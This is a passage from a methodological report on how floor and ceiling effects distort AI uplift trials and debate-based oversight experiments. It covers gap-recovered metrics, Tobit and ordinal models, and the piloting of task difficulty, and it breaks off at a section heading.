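| Bowman and colleagues | People, chat, exam questions | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Bowman and colleagues | People, chat, stories | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 0.63 |
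| Khan and colleagues | People, consultancy | 60% | 78% | 89% | 0.62 |
| Khan and colleagues | People, debate | 60% | 88% | 89% | 0.97 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model, consultancy | 48% | 54% | 92.5% | 0.13 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model, debate | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.62 |

In the 2022 study, people using the model also beat the model's own best scores of 66 and 67 percent, so they were not just passing on its answers.

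Khan and colleagues hid the stories because their earlier attempts without hidden information had failed. They first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks. On nine of them, GPT-4's unaided accuracy was already above 70 percent, and debate did worse than the model's best result without debate. They then tried GPQA, a set of science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40 percent. This left plenty of room for improvement, but the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. An experiment therefore needs both a low baseline and helper models that can do better than the judge.

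### The share of the gap recovered

The formula for the last column is

share recovered = (aided − unaided) / (best − unaided).

The share of the gap closed is a measure that comes from research on training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak model could supervise a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the three scores they used. The unaided score is that of a small model trained on correct answers, the aided score is that of a large model trained on the small model's answers, and the best score is that of the large model trained on correct answers. A share of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the work, reported that a GPT-2-level supervisor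 could bring out most of GPT-4's capabilities.

The share has an advantage over the difference in points because it allows for how much room there was to improve. Guessing does not affect the share either, provided that judges guess whenever they don't know, because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. In the earlier example of four-option questions, an aid raised novices' knowledge from 10 to 40 percent and their scores from 32.5 to 55 percent. If the best possible score is 100 percent, the share is one third whether it is calculated from knowledge or from scores.

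But the share of the gap that help closes becomes very imprecise when the gap is small. Suppose help raises one judge's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and another's from 85 to 87.5 percent, and the best available accuracy is 90 percent for both.

| | Unaided | Aided | Best | Share | Share if the aided score is 2 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15/30 = 0.5 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
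| Narrow gap | 85% | 87.5% | 90% | 2.5/5 = 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A two-point error in the aided score moves the first share by 2/30, or 0.07, and the second by 2/5, or 0.4. Errors of that size are common. If answers are independent, the aided score has a standard error of two points after about 470 answers in the first case and 270 in the second. To measure the second share as precisely as 470 answers measure the first, researchers would need about 9,800 aided answers, even if they knew the other two scores exactly.

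The gap can also close completely. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the share of the gap recovered as invalid when the weak model outperforms the strong one trained on correct answers. On a mathematics test in the same paper, even the best models scored only 7 to 13 percent, so a floor effect kept the gap small.

An error in the best score matters too. Khan and colleagues took their figure of 89 percent for people with the story in front of them from a broader set of hard questions, rather than measuring it themselves. They called it a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. If the true figure is 100 percent, the share of the gap recovered by human judges falls from 0.97 to 0.70 with debate and from 0.62 to 0.45 with consultancy. The human baseline also came from a separate run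 with 24 questions, while the aided scores came from 47. The result for model judges is firmer because the team measured all three scores. It reported that debate recovered about 60 percent of the gap on a larger set of 400 questions.

### Judges who can already answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for tasks that were still difficult for AI models, but most of the benchmarks they surveyed were saturated or had unreliable answers. They chose programming problems and visual logic puzzles and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. Because the proposer always defended its own solution, this comparison is fairer than one with a consultant who has to defend an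 assigned falsehood.

They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 0.14 to 0.16 in three pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. For one of the pairings where debate helped, they then replaced the judge with a stronger model and tried a simpler prompt, leaving the debates unchanged.

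| Judge | Prompt | Without critic | With critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (not significant) |

(The published gains differ slightly from the rounded scores.)

Scores with the critic barely changed, so the gain shrank almost entirely because the judge's unaided score rose. For the weaker judge, the simpler prompt alone halved the gain. Half of the original benefit therefore depended on instructions that had made the judge worse at working alone. Researchers who want a wide gap should check that they have not created it by handicapping the control condition.

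The judges' scores levelled off at about 0.84, well below the maximum of 1 and close to the critic's own score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The share of the gap recovered therefore depends on which score counts as "best". If it is a perfect score of 1, the share falls from 0.46 in the first row to 0.11 in the last. If it is the critic's score, the weaker judge recovered nearly all of the gap, and the stronger judge had almost no gap to recover.

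The two unsuccessful pairings show why researchers must measure the gap on the task the judge performs, which here was checking solutions. In one, the debater could solve 65 percent of the programming problems and the judge 52 percent. That 13-point gap was wider than the 9-point gap (74 and 65 percent) in the pairing where debate helped. But the critic was hardly better than the judge at checking solutions, so it had little to add. The judges in these two pairings also checked solutions less often after a critic had given an opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

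In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also hid nothing from the judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The table adds the share of the gap recovered, taking 100 percent as the best score, and the odds ratio.

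| Judge | Before | After | Points | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | −0.06 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | −0.11 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | −0.43 | 0.6 |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. The debaters ranked above all these models on general leaderboards, but the models could already answer most of the questions. Measured in odds, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about as much as people did, so the contrast in the paper's title is partly a ceiling effect. Measured by the share recovered, Gemini 3 Flash seems to have gained the most, although its three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

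The ceiling may also have contributed to the losses. A judge who is right 85 percent of the time has far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a debate made such a judge switch its answer in a random tenth of cases, accuracy would fall to 78 percent, about where Claude Sonnet 4 ended. But the ceiling cannot explain every failure, since Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

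Random switching moves people who start below 50 percent up towards chance, so only accuracy above 50 percent shows that the debates led people to the truth instead of merely unsettling them. The human percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which gives an interval of about 48 to 68 percent for the final score. A second group, who read debates before discussing them, rose from 52 to 63 percent, which makes a real benefit more likely. The advantage over consultancy is less certain because consultancy judges started at 51 percent and ended at 49, so much of the contrast comes from different starting points.

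Carro and colleagues also created a gap artificially, by instructing half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. This lowered average accuracy to between 50 and 54 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, but the other three models changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 52 percent because it was right 91 percent of the time when given a true belief and 13 percent when given a false one. This resembles the earlier example of an arm split between 10 and 90 percent chances of success. Judges that kept to a false belief may also have just been following their instructions.

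### Missing information and missing skill

Hiding a text from the judge keeps a gap between its unaided and best performance however capable it becomes, because even an excellent reasoner cannot know what happens in a story it hasn't read. Researchers can use the strongest available model as the judge and measure its best performance by showing it the text. Khan and colleagues also argue that a judge who can answer from its own knowledge may ignore the debate. Some real supervisors also lack access to what the AI has read, for example when it has read thousands of documents that they have no time to open.

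Future supervisors may lack the ability to follow an argument, and these experiments hardly test that. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the judge is less capable than at least one of its advisers and that accuracy depends only on capability. In these experiments, however, GPT-4-Turbo is much more accurate with the story than without it, although its capability is the same. Khan and colleagues accept this limitation and add that their results depend on verified quotations. Without such quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

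Their analysis of mistakes supports the objection. In 67 percent of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer used evidence poorly, and in only 2 percent did the judge use faulty logic. The experiment mainly tested whether the judge got to see the right passages. Elasky and colleagues likewise report that in earlier studies debate lost some of its advantage when judges could see the passage.

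Gaps in skill are closer to the eventual problem than hidden information is, but they are harder to maintain. A judge that is weaker in general may still know the answers, as most of the models in the 2026 debates did, and a gap that was wide enough for one generation of judges can disappear with the next. Hidden information is a fair substitute for a skill gap when testing whether a debate brings out evidence, but a poor one when testing whether a judge can recognise a flaw in reasoning that is fully visible.

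A trial that gave the text to a randomly chosen half of the judges, like the one suggested earlier for the virology problems, would show whether debate helps only by supplying evidence. The QuALITY questions would now be too easy for such a trial with strong model judges, because GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 percent of them correctly when it could read the text.

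## What analysis can recover when scores have piled up

When scores have piled up at the floor or ceiling, the surest remedy is to repeat the trial with tasks of more suitable difficulty. That can be expensive; the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. Researchers therefore try to get more information from the scores they already have. How much they can recover depends on how many scores are at the floor or ceiling and on what they are willing to assume about the people who got them.

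### Detecting a floor or ceiling

The simplest check is to chart how many people got each score, separately for each arm. A hard limit on scores produces a spike at that limit. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* demonstrates this with simulated data by changing every score above 33 to 33. This produced a spike and lowered the average, but the median (the middle score) changed less. A median does not move until half the scores reach the limit.

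The next step is to calculate the share of people at each extreme. Health researchers compare it with the 15 percent limit mentioned earlier. They usually credit the rule to *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), which based its criteria on existing guidelines and on consensus within the research group. The rule is therefore a convention. For example, *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures, adopted 15 percent because previous studies had used it.

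The rule can raise false alarms on short scales. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* applied it to a survey of trainee science teachers in Indonesia. All 22 items in three of the survey's four parts broke the rule, with about half of the answers at the maximum. Two of the six items in the fourth part also broke it, although answers there averaged 2.6 on what appears to be a scale from 1 to 4. If people spread their answers evenly over four options, 25 percent would be at each end.

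The rule can also miss a ceiling that matters. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), simulated people took the same test as their average ability rose. When 0.2 percent of them had perfect scores, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability among the top fifth was 0.55. It fell to 0.38 at 7.4 percent, half the conventional limit, and to 0.28 at 24.7 percent.

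*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted learning, called a smaller share of near-maximum scores a limitation. Before the course, two of its 19 students (10.5 percent) were near the maximum on a measure of critical thinking. The concern was reasonable because the average score was already 81 percent of the way up the scale. The small sample was a bigger problem, though, because the study had 80 percent power only for a change of at least 0.67 standard deviations, and the observed change was 0.35.

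A smaller variance in the better-scoring arm, as in the security training study, is another warning sign, but an unreliable one. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated six kinds of scores and pushed each towards a floor. The variance grew in one kind and rose before falling in two others. For a pass-or-fail task, comparing variances adds no information, because the success rate alone determines the variance.

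### Estimating scores above the maximum

The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin proposed in 1958, is a form of regression for data with a limit. It assumes that each person has an underlying score z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The recorded score is z if z is below the test's maximum, and the maximum otherwise. A recorded 20 out of 20 therefore means that z is at least 20, and statisticians call such a score censored.

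Suppose the underlying scores average 16 without AI and 19 with it, with a standard deviation of 4 in both arms, on a test with a maximum of 20. About 16 percent of the control arm and 40 percent of the treated arm would score above 20 if there were no maximum, but they all get 20. The recorded averages are 15.7 and 17.9, so the gap shrinks from 3 marks to 2.2.

The scores below 20 are enough to recover the original gap. In the treated arm, 60 percent of people score below 20 and 16 percent score below 15. In a normal distribution, those two points lie 0.25 standard deviations above the mean and 1 standard deviation below it. The 5 marks between them cover 1.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 4 marks and the mean is 20 − 0.25 × 4 = 19. In the control arm, 84 percent score below 20 and 16 percent score below 12, which gives a mean of 16, 3 marks lower than in the treated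 arm.

The full model uses every score instead of two points on the curve. It finds the values of μ and σ that make the recorded scores most probable, where each score y contributes

(1/σ) × φ((y − μ)/σ) if y is below 20, and

1 − Φ((20 − μ)/σ) if y is 20.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. With many people and the same spread in both arms, the interval around the estimated gap is only about 5 percent wider than it would be on a test with no maximum.

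The estimate loses precision quickly as more people get full marks. If the underlying averages were 22 and 25, then 69 and 89 percent of people would get full marks, and the recorded gap would be 0.6 marks. The model could still estimate the gap of 3, but with an interval about 1.5 times as wide as without a maximum. If it also had to estimate a separate spread for each arm, the interval would be about three times as wide.

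The Tobit model mainly corrects the estimated size of the effect and does much less to improve the chance of detecting one. In the first example, an ordinary significance test on the recorded averages needs just over 30 people per arm for 80 percent power, and the Tobit model needs about as many. If scores had no maximum, 28 would be enough. The difference is small because the ceiling shrinks the spread of scores along with the gap between the averages.

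Leaving out the people with full marks shrinks the measured gap further. In the first example, the remaining people average 14.8 and 16.4, a gap of 1.6 marks. Šimkovic and Träuble describe an earlier simulation in which researchers deleted scores at the ceiling before fitting an ordinary growth model. The model still underestimated growth, and did worse than a Tobit model.

In *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, when 30 percent of scores were at the ceiling, the ordinary estimate was 38 percent too small, while the standard Tobit estimate was about 2 percent too large. When one set of scores had one and a half times the spread of the other, the ordinary estimate was 72 percent too small and the Tobit estimate was again within 2 percent of the true value. But Šimkovic and Träuble point out that a model naturally does well on data generated from its own assumptions,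 and that most evidence for the Tobit model comes from data with artificially cut-off scores.

### When the correction is wrong

The correction makes sense only if scores above the maximum mean something. Suppose the test covers the 20 safety steps in a procedure. Someone who knows all 20 has nothing left to learn, so 20 is their true score. The real gap is then 2.2 marks, and the model's estimate of 3 is too high because it allows for scores above 20.

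The model's estimate can also be wrong when an AI supplies finished answers. Suppose the AI gives 30 percent of the treated arm a perfect answer and doesn't help the rest, who score like the control arm. The average recorded gain is 1.3 marks, but the two-point calculation above estimates 2.7 because it treats the extra perfect scores as the result of a rise across the whole arm. The treated arm's apparent standard deviation would also rise from 4 to 5.7, which might alert the researchers to the problem.

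On many tests, scores flatten gradually, as they do on the S-shaped curve, so they are compressed well below the maximum. A model that adjusts only the perfect scores will miss part of this compression.

### A ceiling on school tests

How much a ceiling matters also depends on what the scores are used for. In *Value Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts (2010) imposed artificial ceilings on real test scores and recalculated value-added measures, which judge teachers by how much their students' scores improve. Moderate ceilings barely changed the estimates for teachers, but severe ones changed them a great deal. According to Šimkovic and Träuble's summary, ordinary regression performed reasonably well until the ceiling affected more than half of the scores, although a Tobit model was considerably better. Gradual flattening did somewhat less damage than a sharp cut-off.

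This is reassuring for studies that only need to rank groups, because a moderate ceiling affects some students in most classes, so the order of the teachers can stay the same even if the differences between them shrink. It is less reassuring for a developer who has to decide whether an AI model's effect exceeds a fixed threshold. In the worked example, only 28 percent of all scores were at the maximum, yet the gap was 27 percent too small. In the Gap experiment, where 68 percent of individual documents got full marks, the ceiling was more severe than the levels at which ordinary regression did well even for teachers.

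### How ordinary tests perform

Šimkovic and Träuble compared several standard statistical tests by simulating pairs of groups with 50 people each. They kept the underlying difference constant, moved both groups towards a floor, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Most tests went from nearly always detecting the difference to rarely detecting it, but some lost sensitivity sooner than others.

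The table covers four kinds of scores. A *t*-test compares two averages. A log or logit *t*-test does the same after converting the scores to a scale that spreads out the crowded end. A rank-based test uses only the order of the scores. A trimmed *t*-test discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores. The last two columns give the largest shortfall behind the best test, in percentage points of detection rate.

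| Kind of score | Best test | Rank-based test | Trimmed *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at zero, no maximum (gamma distribution) | Log *t*-test | 3.2 | 20 |
| Floor at zero, no maximum (beta prime distribution) | Log *t*-test | 20.1 | 60.8 |
| Any value between 0 and 1 | Logit *t*-test | 19.1 | More than 19.1 |
| Whole marks from 0 to 7 | Rank-based test | – | 49.9 |

The size of each shortfall depends on the settings Šimkovic and Träuble chose, so the ranking of the tests is more informative than the numbers. On whole marks, which are common in uplift studies, the logit *t*-test was up to 25.3 points behind the rank-based test. On a fifth kind of data, ratings in a few ordered categories, every test except the trimmed one performed about equally well. The trimmed test's poor results suggest that the extreme scores, which a researcher might be tempted to discard, hold much of the remaining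 information.

A good method should give less certain results as scores crowd together. Confidence intervals based on log-transformed gamma scores widened around the true difference, as they should, while those based on raw scores narrowed around zero. Switching to Bayesian methods does not in itself prevent this error. A Bayesian *t*-test, which weighs the hypothesis of a difference against the hypothesis of none, increasingly favoured no difference for every kind of score, transformed or not.

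### Using order or a single threshold

An ordinal model treats marks as ordered categories and does not assume that they are equally far apart. In the most common version, ordered logistic regression, the log-odds of scoring above each level k are

ln(P(score > k) / P(score ≤ k)) = a − cₖ + d × T,

where a is the control arm's position on the underlying scale, cₖ is the difficulty of passing level k, and T is 1 for people with the aid and 0 for the rest. The model needs no guess about scores beyond the maximum. It does assume that the aid multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^d, at every level.

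The security training results can be used to check this. The odds of scoring above 30 marks were 1.9 times as high with matched training as with ordinary training. At the two lower levels the odds ratio is infinite, because everyone with matched training scored at least 30, while 9 of the 40 people with ordinary training scored below 30. The groups are small, but if this difference between levels is real, a single odds ratio would average over it.

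Šimkovic and Träuble fitted an ordered logistic model to data generated by the same kind of model. Its estimate stayed close to the true difference at every level of crowding, but its interval widened as crowding increased. A different model, designed for whole-number scores, overestimated the difference on the same data. They used these simulations to revisit the dispute over cleanliness and moral judgment. If the effect had been as large as in the original study, the ordered logistic model would still have found a difference at the difficulty of every item in the replication, so the ceiling probably did not hide the effect.

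A cruder option is to split the scores at one threshold and compare the shares above it. This assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it ignores differences between scores on the same side of the split. In the first Tobit example, comparing the recorded averages needs just over 30 people per arm for 80 percent power. A split between full marks and everything lower needs about 50, and a split midway between the two underlying averages needs about 42. When most people have full marks, a split can need fewer people than a comparison of averages. With underlying averages of 22 and 25, comparing the shares with full marks needs about 59 people per arm, while comparing the averages needs about 76. This may be partly why splitting the Gap documents at full marks gave a clearer result than comparing their averages.

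### Borrowing strength from other tasks

If a study has several tasks, a hierarchical model can analyse them together. It assumes that the aid's effects on the tasks, measured in log-odds, come from a common distribution with mean d and standard deviation τ. The estimate for a task with few successes then moves towards the others, and moves further when τ is small.

In the invented trial, the interval for the odds ratio on the very hard programming fault alone was about 0.2 to 23. If the assistant's effect is exactly the same on all three faults, combining them narrows the interval to about 1.3 to 3.8. If τ is 0.5, so that the effect on about two thirds of tasks is within a factor of 1.6 of the typical effect, the interval for the very hard fault is about 0.6 to 7.4. Most of the improvement comes from the middling fault and from the assumption that the faults are alike. Three tasks are too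 few to estimate τ well, so the researchers would largely be choosing it themselves. The pooled analysis of the laboratory trial, with five tasks, had the same problem.

Pooling can also make a floor or ceiling more influential. Šimkovic and Träuble note that analysts often give more weight to items with less noise, which makes the combined estimate worse if crowding has biased those items. In percentage points, the easy and very hard faults each show a gap of one point with a narrow interval, so weighting the three gaps by their precision gives a combined effect of 1.6 points, compared with a plain average of 7.3. In log-odds, the same two faults have the widest intervals, so they get the least weight.

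### Counting rare successes

Near a floor, the usual significance formulas become unreliable because they treat small counts as if they varied smoothly. Fisher's exact test avoids this by fixing the total number of successes and calculating how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly between the arms. It assumes only that people were randomly assigned and that one person's result does not affect another's.

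Suppose two arms of equal size have five successes in total, all in the arm with the aid. If the aid were useless, each success would be about equally likely to fall in either arm, so all five would fall in the aided arm about once in 32 trials (1/2⁵), a one-sided *P* value of about 0.03. This holds whether the arms have 100 people each or 5,000. Four successes to none would give about 0.06. The test helps researchers avoid reading too much into a few successes, but it cannot make up for having so few. With one success against two, as on the very hard fault, the one-sided *P* value is 0.5.

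### What the test did not record

All these methods work with differences that are still in the data. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* tested whether a scale with built-in limits could rank strong performers better than a standard item response model. When a quarter of the simulated people had perfect scores, both models gave the top fifth only about 43 distinct estimates, down from nearly 370 when perfect scores were rare. People who answer every item correctly have identical records, so no model can separate them. A Tobit model can estimate how far above the maximum they are on average, but that estimate comes from the scores below the maximum and the assumed shape of the curve.

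Having several methods creates a further problem if researchers choose one after seeing the results. When there is no real effect, each test at the usual threshold has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, so five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of at least one. The chance is lower for different analyses of the same scores, because they tend to agree, but it is seldom easy to calculate. In the cleanliness dispute, none of the critics' analyses found an effect, and that agreement strengthened their conclusion. An effect found by only one of the methods would have been weak evidence, even if that method suited crowded scores.

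Researchers should therefore report every analysis they tried and correct for the number of them, or present the favoured result as a hypothesis for another trial. The discount can be small when there was little choice of analysis, as when two thirds of scores share a single value and the only natural split is between that value and the rest. It should be larger when the researchers also chose the milestones, the tasks to pool or the value of τ. They can avoid most of the discount by deciding, before they see any scores, what share at the maximum or minimum would make them switch to another method, and which method that would be.

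## Choosing task difficulty before a trial

A team planning a trial can reduce the need for such corrections by settling the difficulty beforehand, in this order:

1. Name the decision that the study will inform.
2. Define the task, including the marking, the time limit, the participants and the control condition.
3. Pilot the task in both arms.
4. Estimate the baseline, with its uncertainty.
5. Adjust the difficulty and pilot again.
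6. Fix the rules for any later change.
7. Calculate the sample size for a range of baselines.

Published advice covers only parts of how to choose task difficulty. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, guideline 27 recommends piloting the whole protocol with people outside the main study and includes the instruction "Check for ceiling/floor effects." It gives no acceptable baseline or pilot size. The 16 experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed the need to work out which tasks are "appropriately difficult", also without a number. For an aid that doubles the odds of success, the best-baseline formula gives a target baseline of 41 percent, and any baseline from about 11 to 81 percent keeps at least half of the largest possible gap.

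### The decision and the task

If a company wants to know whether an AI assistant helps beginners repair programs, researchers can choose from many faults typical of beginners' work and pick one that about 40 percent of beginners can repair unaided. A government may instead want to know whether beginners with the assistant can carry out one particular attack. Researchers then have to accept the difficulty of that attack, because success on an easier task would not show that beginners can carry it out. Under Guideline 26, researchers should choose a single main outcome in advance, match it to the type of deployment decision, and state the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

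One of the experts complained that people often confuse current skill at using an AI model with the skill users would have after a few more years of practice. A task on which people using the model already score 95 percent can measure current skill but leaves almost no room to show improvement. The same expert suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before the study starts, how well the task represents the real activity. Researchers could then register what they expect the results to imply.

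The other details matter because each one changes the baseline. Another expert pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so a control arm always has some technology. If a team pilots the task with a modern code editor and then runs the trial with a plain one, the pilot measures the wrong baseline.

### What a small pilot can show

Suppose ten beginners in a pilot attempt a repair without the assistant and one succeeds. The 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent. This result does little to distinguish a task with a true success rate of 2 percent from one with a rate of 30 percent, because exactly one success among ten people would occur about 17 percent of the time on the first task and about 12 percent of the time on the second.

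The next table shows what several pilot results imply for the main trial. The last column gives the sample sizes from the earlier formula for every baseline in the interval, assuming the aid doubles the odds.

| Successes in the control pilot | 95 percent interval for the baseline | People per arm the trial may need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 130–9,400 |
| 3 of 30 | 2–27% | 145–1,150 |
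| 5 of 50 | 3–22% | 160–750 |
| 10 of 100 | 5–18% | 183–520 |
| 4 of 10 | 12–74% | 130–240 |
| 8 of 20 | 19–64% | 130–174 |
| 12 of 30 | 23–59% | 130–157 |

A team that assumed the smallest pilot's 10 percent rate was accurate would plan for 280 people per arm. If the true rate were 2 percent, that trial would have about a one in four chance of detecting the aid's effect.

Piloting the hard task with more people is a slow way to narrow the estimate of the required sample size. Even with 100 pilot participants, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of nearly three. With only ten participants, four of whom succeed, the uncertainty is already less than a factor of two, because baselines near the middle of the scale all require similar sample sizes. A team that sees one success in ten is therefore usually better off changing the task than measuring its low baseline more precisely.

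About 20 control participants are enough for a workable check of a task's difficulty. If 6 to 12 of them succeed, the whole confidence interval for the success rate lies between about 11 and 81 percent, and the team can keep the task. A task with a true success rate of 40 percent passes this check about 85 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 10 percent passes about 1 percent of the time. With ten participants, only four or five successes would meet the same standard, and a task with a true rate of 40 percent would pass less than half the time.

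Trying many versions weakens the check. If five versions all have a true success rate of 20 percent and ten people attempt each, there is nearly an even chance that at least one version gets four or more successes. The team should therefore pilot the chosen version again with new people.

The treated arm needs a pilot too, because aided people may score near the maximum or may not use the assistant at all. A model's score when working alone gives a quick first idea of the headroom. One expert suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants, and Paskov and colleagues note that agents could expose fragile tasks and loopholes in the scoring at low cost. But agents cannot show how often unaided beginners succeed. Guessing that rate is risky too. In the laboratory trial with novices, the team planned for a baseline nearly three times the one it observed.

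A small pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If four of ten people succeed without the assistant and six of ten succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −23 to 63 percentage points. The smallest effect that matters for the decision is a better basis for planning the trial.

### Ways to change the difficulty

Several of the experts recommended measuring sub-tasks, or milestones, so that trials of long, complex tasks still yield some signal. How much this helps depends on which steps the aid improves. Suppose a task has three steps, and 30 percent of the people who reach each step complete it, so 2.7 percent finish. If the aid doubles the odds of completing the first step only, a trial needs about 140 people per arm to detect the difference on that step and about 2,450 to detect it on the full task. If the aid doubles the odds on all three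 steps, the finishing rate rises to 9.8 percent, and the full task needs only about 180 people per arm. Milestones are therefore most valuable when the aid helps with only part of the work. However, researchers must correct for testing more outcomes, and a milestone may have little to do with what the decision-maker cares about.

A hint that gets people past an obstacle raises the baseline if both arms receive it. It can also replace the help the AI would have given, which is probably what went wrong with the virology problems that came with the published paper. Researchers should give hints on steps where they don't expect the AI to help. They can also release hints one at a time and record how many each person needs as a measure of progress.

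**Time allowed.** Suppose the median time to finish a repair is four hours without the aid and two hours with it, and about two thirds of each group would finish within a factor of two of their group's median. With a one-hour limit, 2 percent succeed without the aid and 16 percent with it. With a limit of 2 hours and 50 minutes, the rates are 31 and 69 percent. With eight hours, they are 84 and 98 percent. The middle limit gives by far the largest gap, but it measures who can finish quickly, and an attacker with months to spare may not need that speed. Extending the limit does little for people who are stuck.

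Recruiting participants with more or less skill can change the baseline a lot. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Skilled people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 22 percent, no better than guessing among the four options. Experts in the subject scored 70 percent in one study and 81 percent in another. Advanced students of the subject might score in between, but their results may not apply to the people the decision concerns. Cost already leads researchers to make such substitutions. One expert studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

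Familiarity with AI is a separate skill, and an expert from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used AI tools, even on a task of suitable difficulty. Guideline 33 recommends measuring prior AI use and performance on a preliminary task before random assignment. A team can use those measurements to screen people or adjust the analysis.

Using several tasks of different difficulty protects against a wrong guess about the baseline. The table shows unaided success rates on three tasks if participants' odds of success are as the team expected, one seventh as high, or seven times as high.

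| Participants | Hard task | Middling task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than expected | 2% | 9% | 36% |
| As expected | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Much stronger than expected | 44% | 82% | 97% |

At least one task has a useful baseline in every row. However, participants spend much of their time on tasks that provide little information, and a long laboratory procedure leaves no time for three versions.

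In an adaptive test, people get a harder task after a success and an easier one after a failure. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, Fluid Benchmarking, that uses this method to test AI models with less random variation. In an uplift study, however, both arms would drift towards tasks on which they succeed about half the time, so their raw success rates would look alike and researchers would have to compare estimated abilities instead.

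That requires a set of tasks of known difficulty. Tasks at the floor don't help, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. Liu and colleagues left out cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved for this reason. An AI may also change which tasks are hard. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that models often fail at common-sense questions that people find easy, yet answer advanced scientific ones. A difficulty scale based on the results of unaided people may therefore not fit people who have an AI.

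### Rules for later changes, and the size of the trial

Even a well-piloted task can turn out too hard in the main trial. Under Guideline 18, researchers should not change their measures during a study, but if they have to, they should report both the original and the revised analysis. Guideline 32 recommends numerical thresholds, fixed beforehand, that trigger a review or a pause.

Such a threshold can use the success rate of both arms combined, so nobody has to look at the effect. If a team expects success rates of 40 and 60 percent, about half of all participants should succeed. It could pause and make the task easier if 12 or fewer of the first 40 people succeed. This would happen less than 1 percent of the time at the expected rates, but almost always if the true rates were 10 and 18 percent. If it changes the task, the team should analyse the first 40 people as a separate group, because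 they attempted a different task.

The sample size should be large enough for every baseline consistent with the pilot. If 8 of 20 people succeeded in the pilot and the aid doubles the odds of success, 174 people per arm gives at least 80 percent power across that range. The stricter significance threshold of 0.005 raises this to about 295. Once the baseline is near the middle, the required sample size depends more on the assumed effect than on the exact baseline. At a baseline of 40 percent and the usual threshold, detecting an aid that multiplies the odds by 1.5 takes about 380 people per arm.

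For fields without established effect sizes, Guideline 9's shortcut is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.005 significance threshold, detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 170 people per arm, whatever the baseline. But the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score shrinks near a floor. At a baseline pass rate of 40 percent, the planned effect is a rise to about 60 percent, an odds ratio of 2.2. At 2 percent, it is a rise to 7.6 percent, an odds ratio of 4. A team that used the shortcut on a very hard task would be assuming a much stronger aid, perhaps without noticing.

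### METR's ladder of tasks

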